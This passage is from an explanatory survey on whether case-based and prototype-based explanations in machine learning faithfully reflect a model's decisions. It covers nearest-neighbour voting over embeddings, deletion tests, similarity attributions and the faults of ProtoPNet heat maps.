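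For six of the 25 pairs, the error-free functions are the affine ones. For the other 19, they depend on at most one attribute, and for ten of these only constant functions are error-free. The AND policy is not error-free for any pair. Klein's definition does give a correct answer in the XOR example, but on the Monk's problems it was never more accurate than the usual definition, and on Monk 2 it was clearly worse (84% against 96%).

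The 2020 paper by Couceiro and colleagues extends the theorem to attributes with more than two values. With two labels, a function is error-free exactly when it sorts the values of each attribute into two groups and applies an affine rule to the groups. In one of the paper's examples, objects differ in shape, colour and weight, and only those that are both light in weight and blue belong to class 1. A light yellow circle and a heavy yellow circle are both in class 0, and a light blue square is in class 1. Because weight makes no difference to the class of the yellow circles, the program wrongly puts the heavy blue square in class 1 too.

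With more labels, a function can be error-free only because the program makes no predictions. This happens when every item has its own label, since the equation then has no solution for any three different items.

### Numbers instead of labels

Cunha and colleagues also extend the theory to predictions of positive numbers, such as prices. They define a proportion with a power p, so that a:b::c:d holds if aᵖ + dᵖ = bᵖ + cᵖ. Setting p = 1 compares differences, and letting p approach 0 compares ratios. If attribute j uses the power pⱼ and the answer uses the power q, a continuous function is error-free exactly when

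f(x₁, …, xₙ) = (a₁x₁^p₁ + … + aₙxₙ^pₙ + b)^(1/q),

where none of the coefficients is negative. With all powers equal to 1, this is an ordinary linear formula like the estate agent's 60,000 + 4,000 × size.

Prices often don't add up in this way. Suppose a flat's price is its size times a local rate per square metre, and the rate is 4,000 in one district and 6,000 in another. A 50 m² flat costs 200,000 in the first district and 300,000 in the second, and a 100 m² flat in the first costs 400,000. To value a 100 m² flat in the second district, a program that compares differences computes 300,000 + 400,000 − 200,000 = 500,000. The correct price is 600,000, which a program that compares ratios would compute. The three sales are consistent with both methods, so an owner cannot tell from them which to use.

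Numerical predictions have a guarantee that covers every individual case. If the program compares differences and true prices never differ from some linear formula by more than δ, no prediction is off by more than 4δ, because each of the four flats contributes at most δ. For example, if δ is 5,000, the error is at most 20,000. Yes/no labels allow no such guarantee, because two labels either agree or differ completely. The 2025 paper is purely theoretical, and how well analogical prediction of numbers works on real data remains an open question.

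All of these theorems assume that the attributes determine the answer, but in real records, two firms with the same attributes may have received different decisions. Prade and Richard (2026), in *From numerical proportions to analogical proportions between probabilities*, attach to each profile the frequencies of the possible answers. They report that experiments on two large datasets support the idea that four profiles in proportion also have frequencies in proportion. A bank whose records contain conflicting decisions could then predict an approval rate for firms like the applicant, which would be more honest than giving a single verdict.

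### A faithful proportion as a reason to believe

An applicant should believe a faithfully reported decision only if a guarantor has the same effect in construction as elsewhere. We cannot tell from the four firms whether it does, because the fourth firm's label is the one being predicted.

A unanimous vote may also be wrong. Under the four-condition policy, if the case base contains no fully qualified firm, every triple votes for refusal. The bank could then refuse a fully qualified firm, the only kind its policy approves, and truthfully report that all the triples agreed.

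The bank can provide better evidence by hiding the label of each stored firm in turn, predicting it from the others and reporting how often the prediction was right, especially for changes like the one in the applicant's quadruple. The selection of competent pairs, described earlier, relies on a similar check. But no test on stored firms can cover a combination of attributes that the bank has never seen.

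The 2017 and 2018 papers recommend a test devised by Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld for auditors who can look up the policy's decision for any combination of attributes. The auditor picks two combinations at random, adds them attribute by attribute modulo 2, and checks whether the label of the sum equals the sum of the two labels modulo 2. Frequent failures indicate that the policy is far from linear. The four-condition policy would pass about 84% of these checks, since it differs from "refuse everyone" on only one combination in 16.

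## What is left of the guarantee when a neural network decides what counts as similar?

The bank's programs have so far compared firms on attributes a person chose and can read, such as debt and years in business. A photograph or a paragraph of text has no short list of such attributes. Programs that classify images and texts usually compare *embeddings*, the vectors of numbers a neural network uses to represent its inputs.

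The similarity measure determines which case is retrieved, which is why swapping two weights reversed the bank's decision in the first loan example. For example, suppose a query lies at (0, 0), case P at (0.1, 0.6) and case Q at (0.5, 0.1). If both squared differences have a weight of 1, the squared distance is 0.01 + 0.36 = 0.37 for P and 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26 for Q, so the program retrieves Q. With weights of 4 and 1, the distances become 0.40 for P and 1.01 for Q, so it retrieves P. The designer could at least print these weights beside the retrieved case.

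An embedding has no such weights to print. Stretching the space is another way to weight an attribute. Doubling everyone's first coordinate and then using equal weights gives the same distances as weights of 4 and 1. A neural network can stretch and bend the space differently in different places, so no single pair of weights describes the result. The embedding may also have hundreds of coordinates, most of which don't correspond to anything a person could name.

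### Voting among embeddings

The last layer of an ordinary neural classifier turns the embedding into a probability for each class. A deep nearest-neighbour classifier drops that layer. Instead, it stores the embeddings and labels of the training cases, computes the embedding of a new input, and takes a vote among the closest cases.

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018), an early version, searches for neighbours at every layer of the network, not only at the end. It finds 75 at each layer and predicts the most common label among all of them. It also compares the number of neighbours with other labels to the numbers found for several hundred held-out examples, to show whether that much disagreement is unusual. On handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs, accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the original network's. However, a complete explanation would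 be long, with 300 neighbours for four layers, and it may omit some of the true nearest neighbours because the search is approximate.

Card, Zhang and Smith (2018), in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, trained the network for this kind of prediction from the start. Every training case has a vote, and its weight falls quickly with distance:

P(class c) = (sum of wᵢ over the cases with label c) / (sum of wᵢ over all cases), where wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ²)

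and dᵢ is the straight-line distance between the embedding of the new input and that of case i. On eight of nine collections of tables, images and texts, accuracy was within 0.3 points of an ordinary network of the same size. On the ninth, which concerned types of forest, it was 1.4 points lower.

The full explanation is every training case and its weight in the vote. Card and colleagues tested how well a short list could replace it and found that the ten closest cases alone gave the same label as the full vote for 77% to 99% of test inputs, depending on the dataset.

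An honest letter from the bank would give the weights as well as the cases, because the weights carry information that the cases and labels lack. The formula divides by the total weight, so weights of 0.002 for one class and 0.00002 for another give the first class a probability of 99%, even though no stored case is close to the input. One test image showed wide-legged trousers, which were rare in the training data. The program classified them correctly and its closest cases looked similar, but their weights were low. Card and colleagues therefore turn the undivided sum of weights into a score for how well the training data support a prediction. When they left one type of forest out of training and tested on it, this score averaged 0.2, while a comparable score based on an ordinary network's probabilities averaged 0.9.

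Card and colleagues concede that it is still difficult to explain why the network weighted the cases as it did.

### The wrapper-box experiments

Su and colleagues' *wrapper boxes*, whose deletion procedure came up earlier, apply the same idea to language. Su and colleagues fine-tuned three language models, BART-large, DeBERTa-large and Flan-T5-large, on each task. They took the representation just before the final layer, averaged it over the words of the text, and gave the result to three simple classifiers:

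- **kNN** took an equal vote among the five closest training cases.
- **A decision tree** sorted the new text into a group by learned rules and took a vote among the training cases in that group.
- **L-means** divided the training cases into two or three clusters and gave the new text the majority label of the nearest one.

One task used ToxiGen, a collection of statements generated by the language model GPT-3, of which people had rated 9,900 for toxicity. The other used e-SNLI, about 569,000 pairs of sentences. There the classifier has to say whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Accuracy on new texts was as follows:

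| Network | ToxiGen, original | ToxiGen, kNN | e-SNLI, original | e-SNLI, kNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large | 80.9% | 81.6% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| DeBERTa-large | 82.8% | 83.7% | 91.8% | 91.0% |
| Flan-T5-large | 81.4% | 81.4% | 90.9% | 90.2% |

None of the six differences in accuracy is statistically significant at the 5% level, but kNN and the original network can still make different decisions. With DeBERTa on ToxiGen, kNN caught 68% of the toxic statements and the original network caught 74%, while kNN raised fewer false alarms. Where the two disagree, the neighbours cannot explain the original network's decision.

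Su and colleagues also tried four larger models, including Llama 3 and Mistral, without fine-tuning them. The wrapper boxes did much better than the models' own answers. On ToxiGen, for example, accuracy rose from 72% to 77% with Llama 3 and from 69% to 79% with Mistral. But the wrapper boxes used thousands of labelled examples, while the models were given only a written instruction, so the gain is weak evidence about the value of neighbours.

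Su and colleagues then tested whether removing each set of training cases their deletion procedure proposed changed the prediction. They used the DeBERTa embeddings and compared their classifiers with two methods from *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (Yang, Jain and Wallace, 2023). Those methods work on logistic regression, which bases its prediction on a weighted sum of features, and use influence functions to estimate how a prediction would change if a case had been missing from training.

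| Classifier | ToxiGen: predictions flipped | ToxiGen: median cases removed | e-SNLI: predictions flipped | e-SNLI: median cases removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN | 100% | 211 | 100% | 77.5 |
| Decision tree | 12% | 24 | 3% | 89 |
| L-means | 100% | 6,377 | 100% | 140,523 |
| Logistic regression, fast method | 27% | 51 | 0.4% | 76,446.5 |
| Logistic regression, iterative method | 26% | 33 | 0.1% | 2 |

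The kNN procedure proposed a set for every text (100% coverage), and every proposed set worked (100% correctness). The 211 cases are 3% of the ToxiGen training set, and the 77.5 cases are about one in 7,000 of the e-SNLI pairs.

### What the removal test shows

The procedure guarantees kNN's perfect score because it can, if necessary, delete every case with the predicted label, which forces another label to win. The score confirms that the program can quickly find a set of cases whose deletion changes the prediction, whatever the prediction is. The informative result is the size of these sets, though they may not be the smallest possible.

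The comparison with the influence-based methods is uneven. Yang and colleagues designed them for tasks with two classes, where a prediction flips once its probability crosses a threshold, normally one half. e-SNLI has three classes, so a label's probability can fall below one half and still be the highest. The methods produced a set for 90% of the e-SNLI pairs, but almost none of these sets worked, as one would expect if the methods were solving the wrong problem. ToxiGen has two classes, but about three quarters of its training statements are harmless, and Su and colleagues suspect that this imbalance hurt the methods there.

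They did better in Yang and colleagues' own experiments on five two-class tasks. With features from the language model BERT, removal flipped 72% of predictions about film reviews and 68% about tweets, but only 8% about essay grades. In one example, the classifier judged a favourable film review negative when it mentioned sex and drugs. Removing one negative review that used the same words would have reversed the prediction. A critic could reasonably object that the two reviews have little else in common, and Yang and colleagues hope to support this kind of challenge.

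A deleted case can still affect a prediction if it helped to train the network that measures similarity. Su and colleagues fine-tuned their network on all the training cases, then kept its embeddings fixed while they deleted some. The deleted cases no longer voted, but they had helped to shape the space in which the program measures distance. If Su and colleagues had fine-tuned the network again without them, other cases might have become the nearest neighbours. Yang and colleagues also kept the features fixed, but theirs came from word counts or from a BERT model not tuned on these cases. Deleting a case and refitting the classifier therefore removed everything the case had contributed to that task.

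This matters to anyone who contests a record. Suppose the bank fine-tuned its network on data that wrongly marked a sound firm as a bad risk. Training would have tended to move that firm's embedding towards those of the bad risks. Correcting the label afterwards changes the firm's vote but doesn't move its embedding, or the embeddings of other firms that the error influenced.

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Baradad and colleagues (2025), in *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data*, avoid the problem by training the embedding network only on abstract shapes and textures drawn by short computer programs. Real photographs enter only as stored cases, and the system classifies a new image by a vote among the stored photographs most similar to it. Deleting a photograph therefore removes all its influence, and one can compute the effect on any prediction without retraining.

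The loss in accuracy depends on the task. On ImageNet, a large benchmark of everyday objects, the best such embedding reached 38% accuracy, while an embedding trained on photographs of places reached 47% and one trained on ImageNet itself reached 69%. On flowers, birds and food, the first embedding beat the one trained on places. The deletion test also bears on how much any one case can explain, because fewer than 0.6% of the stored ImageNet photographs changed even one test prediction when the researchers deleted them one at a time.

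### Two readings of the guarantee

On one reading, the explanation is faithful. Su and colleagues write that it covers the wrapper box and not the original network. If an organisation deploys the wrapper box, the original network's last layer no longer decides anything, so the wrapper box's decision is the only one to explain. The program made that decision by counting these five neighbouring cases, and relabelling three of them can change the outcome.

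On the other reading, the explanation covers only the last step of the computation, because the program finds the neighbours after the network has processed the text. The list of neighbours answers two of the three questions asked about the refused firm: which cases the program used, and how their answers became the prediction. It doesn't explain why those cases counted as similar.

Both readings are correct about the facts, but they differ over how much of the process an explanation has to cover. The L-means results suggest that the part left unexplained is large. On ToxiGen, L-means reduces 6,980 training statements to two cluster centres, yet its accuracy was within one point of the original network's for all three models. With DeBERTa, one cluster held 5,154 harmless statements and 26 toxic ones, and the other held 1,671 toxic and 129 harmless. The network had already separated most of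 the training statements by label before any vote took place.

Su and colleagues found that kNN could do badly on the larger models' raw embeddings, so they added an explicit classification step. They fitted a logistic regression and ran kNN on its class scores. The "nearest" statements are therefore those with class scores similar to the new statement's. They need not resemble it in subject or wording, and a reader who assumes they do misunderstands the evidence.

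In one e-SNLI example, the first sentence of the new pair is about two women embracing while holding takeaway packages, and the second is about two women holding packages. The nearest case is about two boys showing their blue-stained tongues. Su and colleagues point out that in both pairs the second sentence paraphrases part of the first, which is a sensible reason to call them alike. But they inferred this reason by reading the sentences, and the distance would be the same if the network had responded to sentence length or to the word "two".

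Some neighbours have even less in common with the query. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares several ways of finding the training examples behind a language model's answer. In one instance it describes, the examples with the most similar representations had no obvious relation to the test item beyond the format of the answer. In another, they seemed unrelated in meaning, but two of their answers were dates, like the test answer. These few hand-inspected instances do not show how common the problem is.

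A designer can respond by claiming less. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model that retrieves the training data whose representations are most similar to that of its output. The paper presents this as a report of similarity in the model's representation space and does not try to establish causation. The similarity claim is true by construction if the same encoder feeds both the retrieval and the prediction. It is weaker than what kNN can offer, because the model does not use the retrieved texts to compute its prediction.

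For a deep nearest-neighbour classifier, a defensible statement would be "These five cases were closest in the network's representation, and three of them were refusals." Calling them "the five most similar firms" claims more, because readers will apply their own idea of similarity.

### Explaining the similarity itself

Several methods try to fill the gap by explaining the similarity score. Ordinary attribution methods, which give each part of an input a share of the credit for a prediction, are poorly suited to this because a similarity score depends on two inputs at once. A logo in one photograph raises the score only if the other photograph contains something the network treats as similar, so an explanation has to assign credit to pairs of parts.

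A simple case makes this clear. Suppose the embedding is linear, so that e(x) = Wx for some matrix W, and the program measures similarity by the dot product of two embeddings. Then

similarity(x, y) = the sum over all i and j of xᵢ Mᵢⱼ yⱼ, where M = WᵀW.

Each term pairs one attribute of x with one of y, and the terms add up exactly to the score. If W doubles the first of two attributes and leaves the other unchanged, M has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. These are the weights from the example of P and Q, so a reader could recover them in this case.

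Real networks are not linear, and there is more than one way to divide the similarity score among pairs of input features. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) introduced BiLRP, which starts from the dot product and passes the score back through the network, from pairs of neurons in one layer to pairs in the layer below, until it reaches pairs of input features. For two photographs, the result is a set of links between regions of one and regions of the other.

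Researchers have used BiLRP to find similarity judgements that were right for the wrong reasons. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) applied it to PubMedCLIP, a network trained on a large collection of medical images. They combined 2,597 chest X-rays from one source, all without COVID-19, with 535 from a more mixed source. A classifier built on the network's embeddings reached 88.6% accuracy, with both classes weighted equally. On the mixed source alone, it reached 75.2% and wrongly flagged 40% of the patients without COVID-19.

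For pairs of COVID-positive images, BiLRP traced the similarity to text-like annotations on the X-rays, which are irrelevant to the diagnosis. A doctor shown one of these images as a match would see a real patient with the right diagnosis and would naturally look for the resemblance in the lungs. The classifier in this experiment did not use a vote among neighbours, but a vote in the same space would rest on the same similarities.

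General-purpose networks had comparable faults. CLIP matched two photographs of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins responded to the truck itself. All three matched photographs of fish by the people in them. When Kauffmann and colleagues pasted the logo onto every truck image, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. A list of neighbours would have done little to reveal these faults, because the retrieved images showed the same kind of object as the query image.

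*Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) describes three approaches for text. The first builds readable parts into the embedding. One such system, S3BERT, reserves sections of the vector for aspects of meaning such as negation or number. It gives "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing" a similarity of 0.76, and can show that the shared concepts raise the score while the different numbers lower it. Someone has to choose the aspects in advance, and a leftover section holds whatever those aspects do not cover.

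The second approach keeps a vector for each word. ColBERT, a search system, finds the best match in the document for each word of the query and adds up the scores. Listing the matches and their scores is faithful to that step because those scores are the terms of the sum. But the network has already mixed information from the surrounding words into each vector, so, as Opitz and colleagues warn, a link between two vectors is not the same as a link between two input words.

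The third approach attributes the finished similarity score to pairs of words, as BiLRP does for images. One such method, integrated Jacobians, guarantees that the attributions add up to the score, but only after users adjust and fine-tune the model. For an unmodified model, the attributions are approximate. A correct total is a useful check, but it doesn't show that each pair received the right share, because many different sets of attributions have the same total.

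All these methods explain why one case is close to the query, but the prediction also depends on which cases were farther away. Explaining why the program retrieved P and not Q would require comparing the explanations of both similarities, and Q is only one of perhaps half a million unretrieved cases. The method of Bley and colleagues addresses this contrast more directly by comparing the cases that settle the vote. If its input is an embedding, though, its scores apply to unnamed coordinates, which someone still has to trace back through the network.

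### Moving the neighbours

Small changes to the input can also change the neighbours. In the example with equal weights, Q is the closest case to a query at (0, 0). If the query moves to (−0.06, 0.07), the squared distances become 0.307 for P and 0.315 for Q, so the program retrieves P. This shift is about a sixth of the distance to either case. A network that magnifies small differences could produce a shift this large from a much smaller change in the original image or text.

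Some changes are accidental. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a program that detects manufacturing defects by measuring how far a photograph's pixels are from those of its neighbours among flawless examples. When they switched to a better method of resizing the photographs, the program went from missing 4% of defects to missing 26%. It had relied partly on fine-grained pixel noise, which the new method smoothed away. The program used no neural network, so even readable inputs don't prevent this problem when the distance adds up thousands of them.

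An attacker can deliberately alter an image so slightly that people see no difference but the network misclassifies it. Papernot and McDaniel hoped that the image's nearest neighbours in the training data would reveal such attacks. An altered image of a panda may still have pandas as neighbours in the network's early layers but school buses in the later ones. This disagreement lowers the program's score for how well the training data support its answer. In their tests, the score was low for images made with the attack methods then available, and attacks designed against the program itself often had to change what the image visibly showed.

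That evidence covers attacks known in 2018. Papernot and McDaniel note that other researchers had already attacked internal representations directly, and they conclude that every layer needs defending. A program that searches only the final embedding, like Su and colleagues', has no earlier layers to compare it with. An attacker who can steer that embedding could in principle choose which cases the program retrieves, and therefore both its prediction and its explanation.

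The list would still be faithful to the vote, since the program counted those cases. A user may notice that a panda's neighbours are school buses, but a list of loan files would show no mismatch that obvious. The bank could repeat the search on slightly altered copies of an application and report how many of the five neighbours stay the same.

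## Do image classifiers built on prototypes show their real reasons?

A list of nearest photographs does not show the user which part of each photograph mattered. Prototype networks are designed to show this by comparing parts of a new image with stored parts of training images and displaying the matching parts side by side. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), in *This Looks Like That*. They wrote that its explanations are "actually used during classification" and that post-hoc methods do not explain how a network decides.

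*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such networks, lists three reasons people consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: its last layer is a simple linear model, its decision rests only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the training data. The first reason has held up well. Critics have mostly objected to the pictures used to represent the prototypes and to the habit of showing only a few of them.

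### How ProtoPNet names a bird

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet to tell 200 species of birds apart in photographs. It classifies a new photograph in five steps:

1. A convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, turns the photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into a grid of 7 × 7 positions. Each position holds a vector z of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. This grid is the *feature map*.
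2. The program stores ten prototypes for each species, 2,000 in all. Each prototype p is a vector of the same length as z. The program computes the squared straight-line distance d = ‖z − p‖² from every prototype to every position.
3. It converts each distance into a similarity score, s = log((d + 1)/(d + ε)), where ε is a small positive constant. If ε is 0.0001, for instance, a squared distance of 1 gives a score of 0.7, a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6, and an exact match gives 9.2.
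4. For each prototype j, it keeps only the highest of the 49 scores, aⱼ.
5. A linear layer adds up these scores with a separate set of weights for each species c: score(c) = w꜀₁a₁ + w꜀₂a₂ + … + w꜀ₘaₘ. The species with the highest total wins.

In one of the paper's examples, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499 on a prototype of that species' head and 4.392 on a prototype of its wing.

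Training has three stages. In the first, the program adjusts the convolutional network and the prototypes together. It tries to place some part of each training image close to a prototype of the right species and to keep all parts away from the prototypes of other species. At this point a prototype is a free vector that matches no actual photograph. In the second stage, called *projection*, the program replaces each prototype with the nearest vector it can find in the training images of the same species:

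p ← the z closest to p, over all positions in all training images of that species.

After projection, each prototype equals the vector at one position in one real photograph. The third stage readjusts the linear layer and pushes the weights between a species and the prototypes of other species towards zero, so that the program relies less on reasoning such as "it can't be a sparrow, because it has a woodpecker's head".

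To display a match, the program enlarges the 7 × 7 grid of scores to the size of the photograph and overlays it as a heat map. It then draws the smallest rectangle that encloses the highest-scoring 5% of pixels. It does the same for the training photograph the prototype came from and shows the user the two rectangles side by side.

ProtoPNet loses little accuracy compared with ordinary classifiers. In tests with six convolutional networks, it was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the corresponding ordinary classifier on cropped photographs of birds, and with two of the six it was more accurate.

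The five steps are as easy to check as a vote among nearest neighbours, because anyone with the 2,000 scores and the weights can recompute the decision. But the program draws the heat map after the decision, which would be the same without it. Chen and colleagues claim that the program uses its explanations during classification. This is true of the scores but doubtful for the rectangles.

### Where the heat map points

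Enlarging the grid makes sense only if each of the 49 positions describes the piece of the photograph beneath it. In a convolutional network, each layer combines neighbouring positions from the layer before, so the area of the photograph that can influence one position, called its *receptive field*, grows with each layer. In a deep network it may be the whole photograph. In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) noticed that ProtoPNet's code calculates the size of the receptive field but never uses it.

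The user cannot tell from the rectangle whether the score depended on a beak or on the entire image. In both cases, the top 5% of pixels is about 2,500 pixels, roughly a 50 × 50 square.

Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023), in *Keep the Faith*, proved that a position may have nothing to do with the pixels beneath it. Their counterexample is an image of 3 × 3 pixels, all 0 except for a 1 in the top left corner. It passes through two layers whose filters simply copy the value diagonally above and to the left. The second layer computes only every other position, so it leaves a grid of 2 × 2:

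| Image | After the first layer | After the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 |
| 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 | 0 1 |
| 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | |

If we enlarge the last grid to the size of the image, the heat map highlights the bottom right corner, but the only pixel that had any effect is in the top left. A trained network is unlikely to have filters like these, so the example shows that enlarging can highlight entirely the wrong part of the image, but not how often it does.

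Wolf and colleagues call a method faithful if it satisfies six axioms, taken from earlier work on dividing the credit for a prediction among the parts of an input. This is narrower than faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, but it makes the faults of the heat map easy to name. A linear layer satisfies all six axioms with respect to the numbers it receives. The heat map breaks three of them:

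- *Completeness* requires the pixels' credits to add up to the change in the quantity they explain. The distance that counts comes from a single position, but the map assigns values all over the image.
- *Dummy* requires a pixel without influence to get no credit. The bottom right corner in the counterexample has no influence and gets most of the credit.
- *Sensitivity* requires a pixel to get some credit if changing it changes the result. Cutting the map off at the top 5% removes the credit of every pixel below the cut.

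The completeness axiom constrains only the sum of a heat map's values. A heat map could satisfy it perfectly and still belong to an explanation that leaves out 1,990 of the 2,000 prototypes, which would be far from complete in the sense of showing everything in the computation.

Wolf and colleagues also object to the logarithm in the third step, because it makes the species totals nonlinear in the distances and so violates a fourth axiom, *Linearity*. This seems a less serious fault, since the totals are still linear in the similarity scores, which are the numbers ProtoPNet reports.

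### Repairing the map

Their repair, ProtoPFaith, replaces the enlarged grid with Shapley values, a way of sharing out credit that comes from game theory. Let v(S) be the distance between the image and a prototype when the program keeps only the pixels in the set S and sets all others to a neutral value. With n pixels, the credit of pixel i is

credit(i) = the sum, over all sets S without i, of |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! × (v(S with i) − v(S)).

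To compute the credit for pixel i, the program would add the pixels one at a time in every possible order and average the effect of adding pixel i. The credits for all the pixels add up to the difference between the distance for the full image and the distance for a blank one, which satisfies the completeness axiom.

A 224 × 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels and 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ sets of pixels, too many to calculate the credits exactly. ProtoPFaith approximates them by passing averages and variances through the network instead of individual sets. It also drops the logarithm and keeps the numbers in the feature map between 0 and 1, so it explains a slightly modified ProtoPNet.

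To compare the two kinds of map, Wolf and colleagues took the training photograph behind each prototype, for which the distance is zero. They removed pixels in the order of importance that each map gave and recorded how far the distance rose. A more negative score means a larger rise:

| Images | ProtoPNet's heat map | ProtoPFaith |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | −0.0004 | −3.72 |
| Dogs | −0.0018 | −1.85 |
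| Chest X-rays | −0.0014 | −8.82 |

The scores differed by a factor of more than 1,000 in every experiment. The comparison somewhat favours ProtoPFaith, because Shapley values by definition measure the effect of removing pixels. Deletion is also one of the measures that Shanklin and colleagues found to conflict with others. Even so, a map is hard to defend when removing the pixels it ranks as most important has almost no effect.

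The repaired maps cover most of the photograph, including much of the background, rather than picking out parts such as heads and wings. For chest X-rays, the prototypes included general anatomy such as the heart and spine. Wolf and colleagues infer that a prototype draws on most of the image and that the network places this information at a more or less arbitrary position in the grid. If so, "this head looks like that head" does not accurately describe the match. The researchers admit that the new maps are harder to interpret, and they leave it to future work to find explanations that are both faithful and easy to understand.

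Xu-Darme and colleagues made a less radical change, keeping the cropped patches but choosing the pixels differently. They examined ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, a variant that replaces the linear layer with a decision tree, on photographs of birds and cars. They replaced enlargement with two methods that trace a prototype's highest score back to the pixels. Smoothgrads measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, averaged over noisy copies of the image. Prototype relevance propagation (PRP) passes the score back through the network layer by layer. When they deleted up to 2% of an image, the traced maps identified the influential pixels better than enlargement did. Wolf and colleagues argue that gradient-based methods break at least one axiom, so neither method is likely to be faithful by their definition.

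Inaccurate patches can make a sound network look biased. In one ProtoTree explanation, the enlarged map seemed to show that the program had matched two tree branches, although the score had also depended on the bird. Xu-Darme and colleagues measured how much of each patch lay within the bird's outline, and found that enlargement often gave a false impression of reliance on the background. Inaccurate patches can also hide a real bias. Xu-Darme and colleagues cite earlier work in which ProtoPNet's maps concealed a network's reliance on an irrelevant mark, such as a watermark. Several successors, including ProtoPShare, ProtoPool, Deformable ProtoPNet and TesNet, inherited ProtoPNet's code and could in theory have the same fault.

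### What a correct location leaves out

Even a map that pointed to exactly the right pixels would show only where the program found a match. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that this can leave much unexplained.

In their first experiment, they took photographs of birds in which ProtoPNet had sensibly matched a prototype of a head to the bird's head. They then searched for a change to the pixels, of at most 8 steps out of 255 in any colour value, that would move the match to the stomach. People could not see the change. In their examples, ProtoPNet still classified the species correctly but now matched the head prototype to the stomach, with an even higher score than before.

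The heat map may well have been right. Hoffmann and colleagues had put noise in the stomach region to make the network respond to it, so a faithful explanation would have to point to the stomach, however absurd that looks. The fault lies in what the network treats as similar, which is the same problem with embeddings discussed earlier.

In their second experiment, which involved no attack, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEGs, which leaves faint traces that people hardly notice. This could easily happen by accident if a laboratory collected its images from two sources. After training, ProtoPNet found strong and sensible matches in compressed test photographs of those species. On uncompressed versions of the same photographs, its similarity scores fell sharply, and its accuracy fell too. The model had partly relied on the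 compression, but its explanation had shown a rectangle around a part of the bird. No map of locations could have revealed this, because the traces were all over the image.

Hoffmann and colleagues urge caution but do not dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They think such faults matter less with birds, where anyone can tell a stomach from a head, than with medical images. Training on deliberately altered images made ProtoPNet more robust but less accurate.

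Another way to get trustworthy locations is to build a network in which each position's output depends only on a small window of the image. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) tested this with windows of 33 × 33 pixels on a related kind of classifier, which scores named concepts and then predicts the species from those scores. The concept scores were accurate, but they often peaked far from the part of the bird that the concept described. Labelling the concepts separately for each training image improved the locations for the body and the outer parts of the bird. Locations for tails and legs remained poor, with fewer than 9% of peaks within about 34 pixels of the right part.

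The audit describes these results as a lack of "spatial faithfulness", but it measured how well the maps agreed with the anatomy of birds. If the network infers the colour of the tail from the colour of the back, a map that peaks on the back faithfully shows the region it used, and only the word "tail" in the explanation is misleading.

### How many prototypes a decision needs

Even with perfect pictures, an explanation can mislead by showing too few prototypes. ProtoPNet decides by all 2,000 scores, and the user typically sees a handful of the highest. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, illustrate the problem with a small network that tells emperor penguins from royal penguins. It has five prototypes, and these are their scores for two photographs:

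| Prototype | First photograph | Second photograph | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 2 | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The first photograph gets 47 points for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network classifies it as a royal. The second gets 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network classifies it as an emperor. But in both cases the prototype with the highest score is the royal's beak, which scores 8. If the program displays only that prototype, the user gets the same explanation for two different answers.

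The explanation of the first photograph isn't false, since the royal's beak was necessary for the answer, though not sufficient. If we delete the beak's score, the totals become 47 and 35, and the network switches to "emperor".

Soria and colleagues therefore look for explanations that are sufficient. With nearest neighbours, an abductive explanation was a set of attributes whose values guarantee the prediction. For an image, the attributes would be pixels, which mean little to a reader and take a great deal of computation to check. An *abductive latent explanation* states the guarantee in terms of the feature map. Write f(x) for the feature map of image x. The explanation is a set E of pairs, each consisting of a prototype and a position, with the similarity between the two. These similarities put a condition φ on the feature map. The set E is an abductive latent explanation of the prediction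 c if

for every image x: if f(x) satisfies φ, then the network predicts c for x.

To check a candidate explanation, the program calculates the highest and lowest score each prototype could have, given the condition. For each rival class, it then chooses the scores within those limits that most favor that class. If class c still wins against every rival, the explanation is sufficient.

There are three ways to obtain the limits:

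- *Top-k* lists the prototypes with the highest scores in descending order. Any score that is not on the list must lie between 0 and the lowest score on it.
- The *triangle inequality* uses the known distances between prototypes. If a vector in the feature map is at distance 3 from prototype A, and A is at distance 5 from prototype B, the vector must be between 2 and 8 away from B.
- The *hypersphere* method combines such facts. If the same vector is also at distance 4 from B, it lies where a sphere of radius 3 around A meets a sphere of radius 4 around B. The smallest ball containing that intersection has a radius of 3 × 4/5 = 2.4. The distance to any other prototype is then known to within 2.4 of its distance from the ball's centre.

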